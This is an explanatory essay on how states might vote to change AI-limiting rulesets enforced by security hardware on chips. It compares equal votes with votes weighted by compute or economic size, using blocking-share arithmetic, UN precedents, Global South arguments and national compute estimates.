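# Weighted voting and one-state-one-vote for changing AI rules enforced by chips

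## How chip-enforced rules would be changed, and what the voters decide

Some researchers have proposed building limits on artificial intelligence into the chips that AI developers use. A small security processor beside each chip would check what the chip is computing and stop work that breaks an agreed set of rules. A group of states could later change those rules by sending the chips a digitally signed update, so the group would need a voting rule. It might give every state one vote, or give more votes to states with more computing capacity or larger economies. The voting rule would largely determine which states could impose a new limit and which could block one. No such system exists, and arguments about how states should vote draw on technical proposals and the experience of other international organisations.

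Chips are a plausible place to enforce such limits because the most advanced AI models need very large numbers of specialised processors, and very few companies supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. People in the field usually call AI computing capacity *compute*.

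### The device and its rules

The *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, is the proposal that deals most fully with changing the rules. The British research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses agreements between states.

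A flexHEG has two main components, a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against the rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. For rules meant to bind the owner in future, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get round the rules or extract the secret keys. The design would be open source so that suspicious governments could look for backdoors.

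A chip's *ruleset* is the set of limits it currently enforces. Under one ruleset that Aarne and Petrie describe, chips would not train a model with more than a certain amount of computation unless the model passed safety checks. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) adds limits on the size of the dataset in a training run. Petrie and Aarne expect that counting the operations behind a result will be fairly straightforward to automate once the device has a reliable record of the computation, but that checking whether a developer ran its safety evaluations properly is more ambitious. Rules against misuse are even harder to automate, since misuse often depends on what somebody does with a result after the chip has produced it. Early votes would therefore probably concern quantities that a chip can measure, with inspections and shared test results covering some of the rest.

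### How far the technology has got

Nobody appears to have built a complete flexHEG. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (April 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms and classed on-chip metering, which includes flexHEG designs, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, but power readings are only one possible input to a guarantee processor. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), another of the proposal's co-authors, split the question of feasibility into six smaller problems and conceded that some remained unsolved.

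Estimates of the time needed vary, partly because they measure different things. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work. Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip mechanism, and that it would then take about four more years for enough chips to carry it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks achievable for built-in hardware. Adding the device to existing chips would be quicker, though an attacker might find it easier to detach. Without such additions, older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees,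 as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

Funding has been modest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced $4.1 million for feasibility research, while Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for a working version. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million for a broader class of devices. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports that US policymakers increasingly favour location verification, a simpler measure that would help regulators find smuggled chips but would not enforce a ruleset.

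### One rule change, from proposal to enforcement

Suppose the current ruleset stops any training run above 10²⁶ operations unless the model has passed agreed safety checks. One member wants to lower the limit to 10²⁵. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities".

The member circulates a text, and the others bargain over it much as they would over any diplomatic text. Engineers then turn the result into software. In this case, that may only mean changing one number in a settings file. A rule about a new training method would need much more code, and governments would be wise to have their own experts read it, because the chips will enforce the code even if it differs from what the negotiators thought they had agreed.

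Each member votes for an update by signing it with its own secret key, which produces a signature that others can check but cannot forge. Every guarantee processor stores the matching public keys. Members who oppose the update do nothing, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Once the update has enough signatures, it can reach the chips through any channel, including offline ones. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures itself before accepting the new rule.

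The data centre operator still has to install the update. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary installation is good enough where chips only report which rules they ran under. It is not enough for a binding limit, because an operator who disliked the new limit could keep the old software. The old ruleset therefore needs an expiry date, after which a chip without a valid ruleset locks down or drops to a restricted mode. If that date is three months away, an operator can keep training under the old limit until then. After that, the chips will stop a run that passes 10²⁵ operations unless the model has passed the checks.

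### What an outvoted state could still do

After the vote, this process requires no further action from the government that lost. Under an ordinary treaty, a government must instruct its companies and perhaps admit inspectors, and it can do these things late, do them badly, or refuse. Aarne and Petrie describe an AI agreement of this kind, which they call verification-based. Chips would supply evidence of what they had run, but the hardware would not prevent a forbidden run. The main deterrent would be retaliation, probably including other states' withdrawal from the rules.

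Agreements like that depend on how much doubt governments will accept. According to *Proving the Negative*, in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

Under a ruleset-based agreement, a state cannot suddenly abandon the limits on its existing chips, because it cannot rewrite the ruleset alone. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish the rules of an AI agreement from the institutions that administer them and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. A voting rule would normally belong to the institutions, but with flexHEGs, every chip would also contain a copy of it. Losing a vote would have more serious consequences for a state than it does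 in most international bodies, so states would have good reason to argue about vote weights before joining.

An outvoted state could still try to evade the rules by using older chips, breaking the device, or starting to produce chips without flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie expect that producing such chips would take long enough for others to react, and add that no single state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

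They worry more about a state breaking the device. A state that had secretly freed its own chips might also have enough votes to block further changes, and could then leave everyone else bound by rules it no longer obeyed. This is partly why they think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, if verification were enough to deal with the risks. The case for binding rulesets is strongest if even a brief violation could do catastrophic damage or give one state a decisive lead, which they did not find especially plausible in 2025.

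### What the members would vote on

*Tightening* a limit, as in the example, puts most of the burden on states whose companies run large training jobs. If every member must agree, the member most willing to accept risk decides how strict the rules become.

A vote to *loosen* a limit reverses who has leverage, because a state with hardly any chips could keep a restriction on everyone else by withholding its signature. This would matter a great deal in a case Aarne and Petrie imagine, where states respond to a major incident by banning all computing jobs above some moderate size and then add exceptions as they learn which jobs are safe. They also discuss a *ratchet*, under which rules could only become more permissive. Making updates optional would have roughly that effect, since users would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Members would then have no way to add a restriction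 when new evidence of danger appeared.

A high voting threshold makes rules hard to change, so it protects whatever ruleset is already in force. This favors AI developers if the first ruleset is permissive and cautious states if it is strict, so members who argue only about votes may be overlooking the importance of the first ruleset's content.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest software might expire after only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly. But a state could hold up a security repair that everybody needs until it gets something else it wants. A lower voting threshold for repairs would reduce that danger, but a majority could then put a new limit in a file labelled as a repair, and the chip would have no general way of telling the difference. Petrie and Aarne also suggest a narrower fast track, in which a smaller majority could change a setting within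 a range that the members had fixed in advance. A chip can check whether the new setting falls within that range. An update to the whole system might need a supermajority.

An update could also change the voting rule itself, by altering which parties may approve later updates or how many votes each kind of update needs. If 60 per cent of the votes were enough for such a change, the members holding them could strip the others of their votes and then pass whatever they liked. Any protection a voting rule gives a minority is therefore only as strong as the threshold for amending the rule. Aarne and Petrie would also like rulesets to restrict the content of future rulesets, but they doubt that anyone can write a principle such as fairness between states precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

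### Thresholds and blocking shares

A member's *vote weight* is the number or share of votes it casts. The *threshold* is the number of votes a change needs to pass. The *blocking share* is the smallest vote weight that can stop a change when every other member supports it.

A change passes if it gets at least *k* of the *n* total votes. If a member with *w* votes withholds them, the others can supply at most *n* − *w*. The change fails if *n* − *w* is less than *k*, which means *w* is greater than *n* − *k*. Votes come in whole numbers, so the blocking share, the fewest votes that can stop a change, is *n* − *k* + 1.

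Take four states with ten votes between them: A has 4, B has 3, C has 2 and D has 1.

| Votes needed (*k*) | Blocking share (*n* − *k* + 1) | States that can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | none |
| 7 | 4 | A |
| 8 | 3 | A, B |
| 9 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 10 | 1 | A, B, C, D |

With a threshold of 6, the three smaller states can together impose a change on A. Raising the threshold to 7 gives A a veto, although A still needs other states' votes to pass a change. B and D can also block a change together at that threshold because they have exactly the 4 votes needed, while C and D are one vote short. If each of the four states had one vote instead, none could block a change alone unless the rule required unanimity.

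Aarne and Petrie say a member needs "at least *n-k*" votes to block a change alone, which is one too few. With a threshold of 7, their formula gives 3, but B's 3 votes cannot stop a change that A, C and D support with the other 7. Under unanimity the formula gives zero, so a state with no votes would have a veto. The error hardly matters when members hold thousands of votes, and it doesn't affect Aarne and Petrie's wider argument that major states would insist on a blocking share. That share would make each of them in effect an *approver*, a member whose signature every change requires.

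This arithmetic leaves open how many votes each state should have. Under one-state-one-vote, every member has an equal vote, whatever its population, wealth or compute. Under compute weighting, members that hold more AI compute get more votes, using whatever definition of "hold" the members can agree on. Under economic weighting, votes depend largely on the size of a member's economy, broadly as they do in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

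## One vote for each state, and the Global South's claim to it

Most international organisations give their members equal votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, cites a dataset of 266 organisations from the period after the Second World War. About 45 per cent decided by majority and 35 per cent by unanimity, both with equal votes, while about 20 per cent weighted their votes.

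If an international body could change the rules on AI chips, many governments in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) would probably ask for equal votes too. Most of them have little compute and small economies, and of the three voting rules, only this one would clearly give them a majority.

The obvious model is the United Nations. Article 2(1) of its Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly decides most questions by simple majority but requires two-thirds for important ones, such as the budget and the admission of new members. In both cases it counts only members "present and voting", which excludes those that abstain.

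### From sovereign equality to equal votes

Sovereign equality means that no state is legally subordinate to another, which does not by itself justify giving states equal votes. Forethought reports that the earliest international organisations took sovereignty to require unanimity, because imposing a decision on an unwilling state seemed to violate it. Technical unions began using majority votes in the nineteenth century because unanimity was impractical for them and their powers were narrow enough that governments were willing to risk losing a vote.

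A government that accepts majority voting has already given up part of what sovereignty used to protect. It can also give up equal votes by treaty, as nearly every UN member did when it joined the International Monetary Fund. Sovereign equality seems to establish only that a state wanting more votes than others owes them a reason.

The UN has been cautious about combining equal votes with binding decisions. Most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council can bind members, but its five permanent members have vetoes, and Charter amendments take effect only if all five ratify them. On AI, states have so far made mainly "soft law" commitments through multilateral bodies, and Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep control of negotiating and implementing these commitments. A two-thirds vote that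 changed what every chip runs would go well beyond these arrangements.

### Who could pass a change

The table below shows the fewest people that a winning or blocking coalition could represent if all 193 UN members joined the chip agreement. Each total is the sum of the UN's population estimates for 2025, starting with the smallest member.

| Rule | Votes to pass | Lowest share of world population | Votes to block | Lowest share of world population |
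|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | about 3% | 97 | about 3% |
| Two-thirds | 129 | about 9% | 65 | about 1% |
| Three-quarters | 145 | about 14% | 49 | under 0.5% |

These are extreme cases. The 129 smallest members range from Tuvalu to countries the size of Chile and have little in common except that they are not large. The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, is a more realistic coalition. It now lists 134 members. If China counts as a member of the group, 133 of them are full UN members, four more than a two-thirds vote needs, and those 133 states contain about four-fifths of the world's people. The Global South could in principle pass a rule change without any rich country's support, but nearly all of its states would have to vote together.

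The coalition might have hardly any AI compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing). Of those, 30 had graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. At least 163 UN members therefore had no graphics processors in public cloud regions, 34 more than a two-thirds majority requires. The count is two years old and leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers, so some of the 163 will have AI chips of their own. Including those chips would not change the result much, because the United States and China together account for about nine-tenths of the world's measured AI cluster performance.

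Moving the General Assembly's rule onto a chip would also make it stricter. Suppose 120 states support a change, 5 oppose it and 68 abstain. The change passes in the Assembly, where abstentions don't count, with 96 per cent of the vote. A chip that requires signatures from two-thirds of the whole membership would reject it, because that takes 129 states. Many small governments miss votes for lack of staff or abstain to avoid offending a larger state, and on the chip every absence or abstention would count against the change. To keep the Assembly's rule, a body would have to require fewer signatures or have a trusted official certify the result.

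### Being bound by other people's rules

The most direct case for equal votes is that states should have a say in rules that bind them. An ordinary treaty doesn't bind a government that refuses to sign it. But because so few companies can make advanced chips, a country that stayed out of a flexHEG agreement might still find that every advanced chip on sale came with the current ruleset. It would then be subject to the rules without having a vote on them.

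In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states agreed to it, partly because a weak state may have no acceptable alternative to agreeing. A government that must accept the ruleset to get the chips is in a similar position.

A compute holder could reply that, for now, the rules would make no practical difference to these countries, since a country that cannot carry out a training run of even a hundredth of 10²⁵ operations is unaffected by a limit on runs above 10²⁵. This is a good reply for limits set that high, but a much weaker one if states respond to an emergency by banning every computing job above some moderate size, since universities and small companies in poorer countries might well run such jobs. A country that built its first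 large data centre in 2035 would also inherit rules that other states had been writing for years.

Buchanan and Keohane don't conclude, however, that every state needs an equal vote. They think an institution has a right to rule if it keeps the consent of democratic states, doesn't persistently violate basic human rights, delivers benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and broadly keeps to its own procedures and goals. It must also be open enough for outsiders to challenge what it does and how it is held accountable.

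By that standard, equal voting could even count against a chip agreement. If the United States refused to join a body in which it had one vote out of 193, the body would control few of the chips that matter and might benefit nobody. A body with weighted votes could do better if it published its code, gave reasons for its decisions and let non-members contest them. Governments in the Global South would presumably answer that they have often been consulted, and that consultation doesn't give them the power to block a decision.

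### Bearing the risk without having the chips

A dangerous AI system could do damage outside the country where it was trained. If a model helped a terrorist design a pathogen or a criminal group break into banks, the victims could include people in countries with no AI chips. Those countries might also find it harder to recover, with weaker health systems and fewer security specialists. It seems hard to justify letting the states that expect to profit from this risk decide alone how much of it to take.

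This argument supports giving such countries some power, but it is less clear whether it supports giving them equal power. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning roughly how much better or worse off the decision could leave them.

This is attractive because, if members vote in their own interest, a simple weighted majority passes a change exactly when the total gains exceed the total losses. Let *gᵢ* be what member *i* gains from the change, with a loss counted as a negative gain, and let the member's vote weight be the size of *gᵢ*. Members that gain vote for the change and members that lose vote against it, so the votes in favour add up to the total gains and the votes against add up to the total losses.

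The same reasoning applies to a new limit on training. Suppose one large compute holder loses 60 units from the limit, and each of 100 other states gains 1 unit from the reduced risk. The gains total 100, so the limit passes. If the risk is smaller and each of those states gains only half a unit, the gains total 50 and the limit fails. Equal voting would pass the limit by 100 votes to 1 in both cases, so it would get only the first case right. If the large holder had most of the compute, voting by compute would defeat the limit in both cases and get only the second right.

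The two cases differ in how dangerous the training run is, which AI experts and governments disagree about. A government that expects catastrophe can use the stakes principle to argue that a country with no chips should have a large vote, while one that thinks the dangers are exaggerated can use it to argue that the votes should go to the companies and countries that stand to lose money. Governments would have to settle most of the argument about AI risk before they could set vote weights this way, and every government would have an incentive to overstate its stakes.

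The principle counts against one feature of equal voting, which is that it ignores population. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are concerned with people, and if people's lives are at stake, a country with more people has more at stake. Tuvalu has fewer than 10,000 inhabitants and India has more than 1.4 billion, so under equal voting one Tuvaluan would have about 150,000 times as large a share of a vote as one Indian. Defenders of equal voting can rightly say that large states would otherwise ignore some interests of small ones, but that justifies some protection and hardly such a large ratio. The argument from risk points towards votes by population, which would greatly help India and Nigeria but would not help most Pacific island states.

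A member's stakes would differ between a vote on a security repair and a vote on a training limit. A limit might also harm developing countries by delaying cheaper medical or farming tools that their citizens need more than people in rich countries do. No fixed table of votes could reflect all these differences, so any of the three rules would be at best a rough approximation of members' stakes.

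### Voting on costs that others pay

Many of the states voting for a tighter limit would have no companies affected by it. Economists who study voting rules worry about such arrangements. Forethought cites Posner and Sykes, who distinguish the costs of reaching a decision from the *exploitation costs* that a majority can impose on those it outvotes. Raising the voting threshold lowers exploitation costs but makes decisions harder to reach.

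The UN has had a dispute of this kind over its budget, one of the few matters on which a General Assembly vote binds members. In 1985 the United States was paying a quarter of the regular budget but had one vote, like every other member. Congress passed the Kassebaum amendment, which cut American payments unless the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to their contributions. The UN kept equal votes, but in 1986 the Assembly adopted a procedure under which members would seek consensus on the budget first. This gave the United States far more control than its one vote in 159 had.

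The episode suggests that equal voting can remain the formal rule despite a large payer's objections, while practice shifts somewhat towards what that payer wants. The parallel is imperfect because an outvoted state could not withdraw its chips from a ruleset as easily as the United States could withhold money from the UN.

In answer to this complaint, a compute holder that votes for a loose limit also imposes a risk on others that they did not agree to take. People who own no factories vote on pollution laws, and few democrats think only factory owners should. The complaint is strongest when the majority has little to lose from a limit and would gain only slightly from it, as in the second case of the example above. A higher voting threshold would guard against some of those changes without giving anyone extra votes.

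### Whether counting compute repeats an exclusion

Supporters of equal votes can also argue that compute is a poor basis for political power because it is unfairly distributed. A state that could not buy chips would get few votes, and so little influence over rules that might keep it from catching up.

The divide is large. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors sort countries into three groups. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training advanced models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has no suitable public cloud chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, whose author advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on AI deepen such countries' dependence on foreign cloud companies and foreign regulation.

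Foreign governments can also limit how many chips a country may buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world's countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply, and the countries facing the cap had no vote on either decision.

But export controls explain only part of the gap. Most countries without AI chips lack the money, electricity or customers for a large data centre, and would still lack them without the controls. A critic could fairly say that these countries are poor, which does not show that anyone has excluded them. The cause of the gap matters if votes are meant to compensate for past unfairness, but it seems irrelevant if they are meant to protect people from decisions that affect them.

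Another reply is that a country may not need its own chips to benefit from AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If prices keep falling, many countries could rent what they need or run freely downloadable models on ordinary machines. The paper answers that the savings are mostly in running finished models, while training remains expensive and concentrated. A country that relies on cheap foreign services also still has to send its data abroad and accept the provider's terms. This answer seems right for the most advanced models, which are also the ones a training limit would cover.

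Developing countries have made this sort of argument before. Forethought notes that they opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, though some of them still supported it in development banks and in organisations that managed commodity trade. Votes in a bank broadly follow the capital that members have put into a common fund, and borrowers can see why the lenders want control of it. A state that holds a great deal of compute keeps its chips and the profits from them. It makes a real concession by agreeing to limits on how the chips are used, but it doesn't pay into a fund that other states can draw on.

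### Consent and compliance

Supporters of equal votes often claim that states are more likely to comply with rules they had a fair part in making. Forethought lists high compliance as a strength of unanimity and lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. Both entries come from theory rather than measurements of how states behaved.

Even with flexHEGs, the regime would need customs officers to look for smuggled chips and governments to report data centres that used old or altered hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* mentions a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. Smugglers could route chips through a country with no AI industry, and a company could build a data centre there to avoid inspection. Governments that see the rules as belonging to other countries would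 have less reason to stop them.

This supports wide membership more clearly than equal votes, because a small state might cooperate in return for money, access to compute or help with its power grid. The agreement could also survive patchy cooperation from fifty states without chips, but probably not the departure of the country where most of the chips are.

There is little evidence on how voting rules affect perceived legitimacy. Forethought describes a survey of people who work at international organisations. The survey linked perceived legitimacy to regional membership, access for non-governmental groups and a deliberative style of diplomacy. Respondents thought organisations that decided by consensus were worse at solving problems. These findings don't compare equal votes with weighted ones, and officials in Geneva or New York may not judge legitimacy the way citizens of Kenya or Bolivia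 would.

### How states have voted on AI at the UN

The General Assembly has usually avoided split votes on AI. In 2024 it adopted two general resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States in March and one led by China in July. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025), adopted on 26 August, set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A late draft, United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), confined both to "the non-military domain". A limit enforced on chips would also apply to military training runs unless states wrote an exemption, so it would cover an area that these governments had agreed to leave out.

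Agreement broke down over the panel's appointment. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to approve the 40 members, over strong objections from the United States. Supporters of equal voting want this kind of result, in which a proposal passes even though the country with most of the world's AI compute opposes it. But a scientific panel can only publish its findings, and the vote does not require any American company to change anything. We cannot assume that Washington would accept defeat as calmly, or that as many of its allies would vote against it, if the result were an update to its own chips.

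For many countries, the more immediate problem has been joining AI governance initiatives at all. The UN's advisory body on AI reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries belonged to all of them. Equal votes among members don't help states that aren't members, so the Global South's claim is partly about membership. A chip agreement negotiated among a dozen producers and compute holders would not satisfy that claim, whatever voting rule they chose.

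### China's new organisation

China has tried to appeal to these excluded countries with its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) find that WAICO's design is unusual in that it would be open to any sovereign state, would not require members to share particular political values, and would also concentrate on development. Most of the Western-led bodies in their sample restrict membership and put more weight on rights and safety.

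Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). None of the 29 belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' opinion piece *Waico*. More states, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

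*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), presents the ratification as an answer to developing countries' severe under-representation in AI governance. One would expect a body with that purpose to give its members equal votes, but it is still unclear whether it does. Guey and colleagues wrote in June, before the signing, that who would decide and who would pay were still open questions. The Russian business site Клерк.ру reports in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) that Russia's foreign ministry has since published the agreement, but neither that report nor the Chinese announcements give a voting rule.

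Even if WAICO gave each member one vote, that would be weak evidence that China would accept the same rule for chips. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. China would risk little by accepting one vote among 38 on such matters.

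### Divided interests within the Global South

A unanimous Global South could pass any rule change under equal voting, but its members want different things. China has the second-largest share of the world's AI compute. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building very large data centres, and India wants an AI industry of its own. On a vote to tighten training limits, these governments might side with the United States against most of Africa. They could also lose. Without China and India, the rest of the Group of 77 would still have 131 votes, two more than a two-thirds majority requires, although those states contain less than half of the world's people.

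A large compute holder would therefore need to persuade only a few governments, and it could offer them chips, cloud credits or investment in return for support. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Kuziemko and Werker found that US aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while the country held one of the Council's rotating seats. They didn't observe anyone selling a vote, but the timing suggests that a vote is worth something to a rich state. Signing an update might become a source of income for a poor government and partly compensate it for having no compute, but this is not the benefit that defenders of equal voting intend.

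Small states also need enough experts to use their votes well. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* discusses this problem under the new treaty on marine life in the high seas, which gives each member an equal vote. African states make up 22 of its 104 parties. A decision on sharing the benefits from marine genetic resources needs three-quarters of the votes, so blocking one would take 27 if every party voted. If the other 32 African states joined, the continent would have 54 of 136 votes, enough to block even a decision that needed only two-thirds. But small delegations cannot attend every parallel meeting, and the article recalls how a few large economies used to settle texts among themselves in the World Trade Organization's "Green Room" before showing them to the other members. African ministers rejected this practice at Seattle in 1999, and the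 talks collapsed.

The same could happen with a ruleset. The United States and China, which together have about nine-tenths of the compute, announced a bilateral dialogue on AI in September 2026. They could agree on the code for an update long before the other members saw it. Those members could still refuse to sign, but to propose something better they would need engineers who could read the code, and some of the poorest members would have to share engineers.

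## Votes in proportion to compute held

If votes were proportional to compute, the United States would control most decisions. Countries without AI chips, which together could pass a decision under the General Assembly's rule of one vote per state, would have almost no votes. The practical argument for accepting this is that states with chips are more likely to join an agreement if they control its decisions.

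A member that holds *c* units of compute gets *c*/*C* of the votes, where *C* is the total held by all members. The definitions of "units" and "holds" would be hard to agree on, because every government would know before the negotiations began which definitions gave it more votes.

### Choosing a unit

Researchers usually measure different chips in units of one standard chip. The research organisation Epoch AI uses *H100-equivalents*, which are multiples of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022.

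The number of H100-equivalents a chip counts as depends on which kind of performance is measured. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits on processing speed. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H20 performs about 15 per cent as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but moves data to and from its memory about 20 per cent faster. Training a large model depends heavily on operations per second, while running a finished model often depends more on memory speed. A million H20s would count as about 150,000 H100-equivalents by operations per second and about 1.2 million by memory speed. If the ruleset mainly limits training, operations per second seem the natural unit, but using them would give China fewer votes than using memory speed.

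### Whose compute it is

Suppose the members hold 20 million H100-equivalents and share 10,000 votes, so each vote represents 2,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre near Abu Dhabi contains 100,000 H100-equivalents, worth 50 votes. An American cloud company owns the data centre, a French AI developer rents all of it, and TSMC made the chips in Taiwan.

| If "held" means | The 50 votes go to | Main difficulty |
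|---|---|---|
| Located in | United Arab Emirates | The host may have little say in what the chips do |
| Owned by | United States | Leases and foreign subsidiaries can obscure the owner |
| Used by | France | Customers can change from month to month |
| Made in | Taiwan | China would oppose its membership |

Which state counts as holding the compute should probably depend on why votes follow compute. If the aim is to satisfy the states best able to break the agreement, location matters most, because the host government can seize the building, keep inspectors out and try to open the chips. If the aim is to protect those harmed by a limit, the French developer has a strong claim, since the limit would stop its training run. The American owner is also harmed if its customers want less computing.

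Manufacture is the weakest basis for allocating votes. It reflects the real power to withhold future chips, but TSMC has no control over a chip once it has sold it. TSMC's dominance would also give Taiwan most of the votes under this definition, which neither China nor the United States would accept.

That leaves location and ownership as the most likely choices. Location is easier to check, and it would give poorer countries some reason to welcome data centres. If votes followed ownership, a data centre that an American company built in Kenya would add to the American vote.

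### What the national estimates count

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest estimate of national shares, introduced in October 2026 and based on customs records. It found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares are counted by location. China's real share may be higher, because smugglers don't accurately declare chips to customs.

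In an older count, from May 2025, Epoch AI placed about three-quarters of the performance of GPU clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together, in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Epoch AI finds clusters through news articles, company announcements and reports on model training. Pilz and Rahman, who worked on the dataset, estimate that it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total in March 2025. Epoch AI also rounds the specifications of Chinese systems and withholds their names. It still considers the overall distribution broadly representative. That may be good enough for research, but a government that fell one vote short would be unlikely to accept it.

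The first estimate leaves 18 per cent for India, the Gulf states, Europe and the rest of the world, and the second leaves about 10 per cent. Although the two estimates otherwise look similar, these countries would together have nearly twice as many votes under the first.

The United States would keep its majority if compute were counted by owner. Epoch AI calculates that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Other American owners would add to that share, although the data do not cover every owner.

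There seem to be no comparable national figures for compute use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it, because many customers work remotely. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI, so a count by use would have to trace many smaller customers. The count of cloud regions by Lehdonvirta and his Oxford colleagues cannot fill the gap, since it shows little about how many AI chips each country has.

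### From a count to votes

FlexHEGs could make the count more reliable than any of these estimates. Each guarantee processor could hold its own secret key and use it to sign a reply to a random message from the counting body, which would count each key once. The signature would show that the chip exists and works, but not who rents it. Proving its location would require another check, such as measuring how quickly it answers computers at known locations. The counting body would have to send inspectors to count older chips, some of them in military buildings, or leave those chips out.

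If each vote required 2,000 H100-equivalents, rounding would leave a country with 500 without a vote. The members could set a minimum, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did when it gave each member at least 0.05 per cent of its shares. If the 163 or more countries without AI chips in public cloud regions each got that minimum, together they would have just over 8 per cent of the votes, slightly less than China.

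The last step is to decide when to recount. If the world's compute doubled in a year and one member added none, its share would halve, so a three-year-old count could be badly wrong. But at each recount, the members would have to settle disputes about the figures and send every chip the new weights. Counting on a single day would tempt owners to move equipment across a border temporarily. An average over several months would be harder to manipulate.

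### What a majority of the compute can do

A member with more than half the votes can pass any change under a simple majority. Under a higher threshold it may need other members' votes, but it can always block a change, because the others together have less than half.

The next table uses Epoch AI's newest estimate and treats all countries other than the United States and China as one group with 18 per cent of the votes.

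| Votes needed | Could the US pass a change alone? | Who could block a change that the US wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Yes | Nobody |
| Two-thirds | Yes | Nobody |
| 75% | No, it needs 3 points more | China, with more than 15 of the others' 18 points |
| 85% | No, it needs 13 points more | China, with more than 5 of the others' points, or the others alone with more than 15 |

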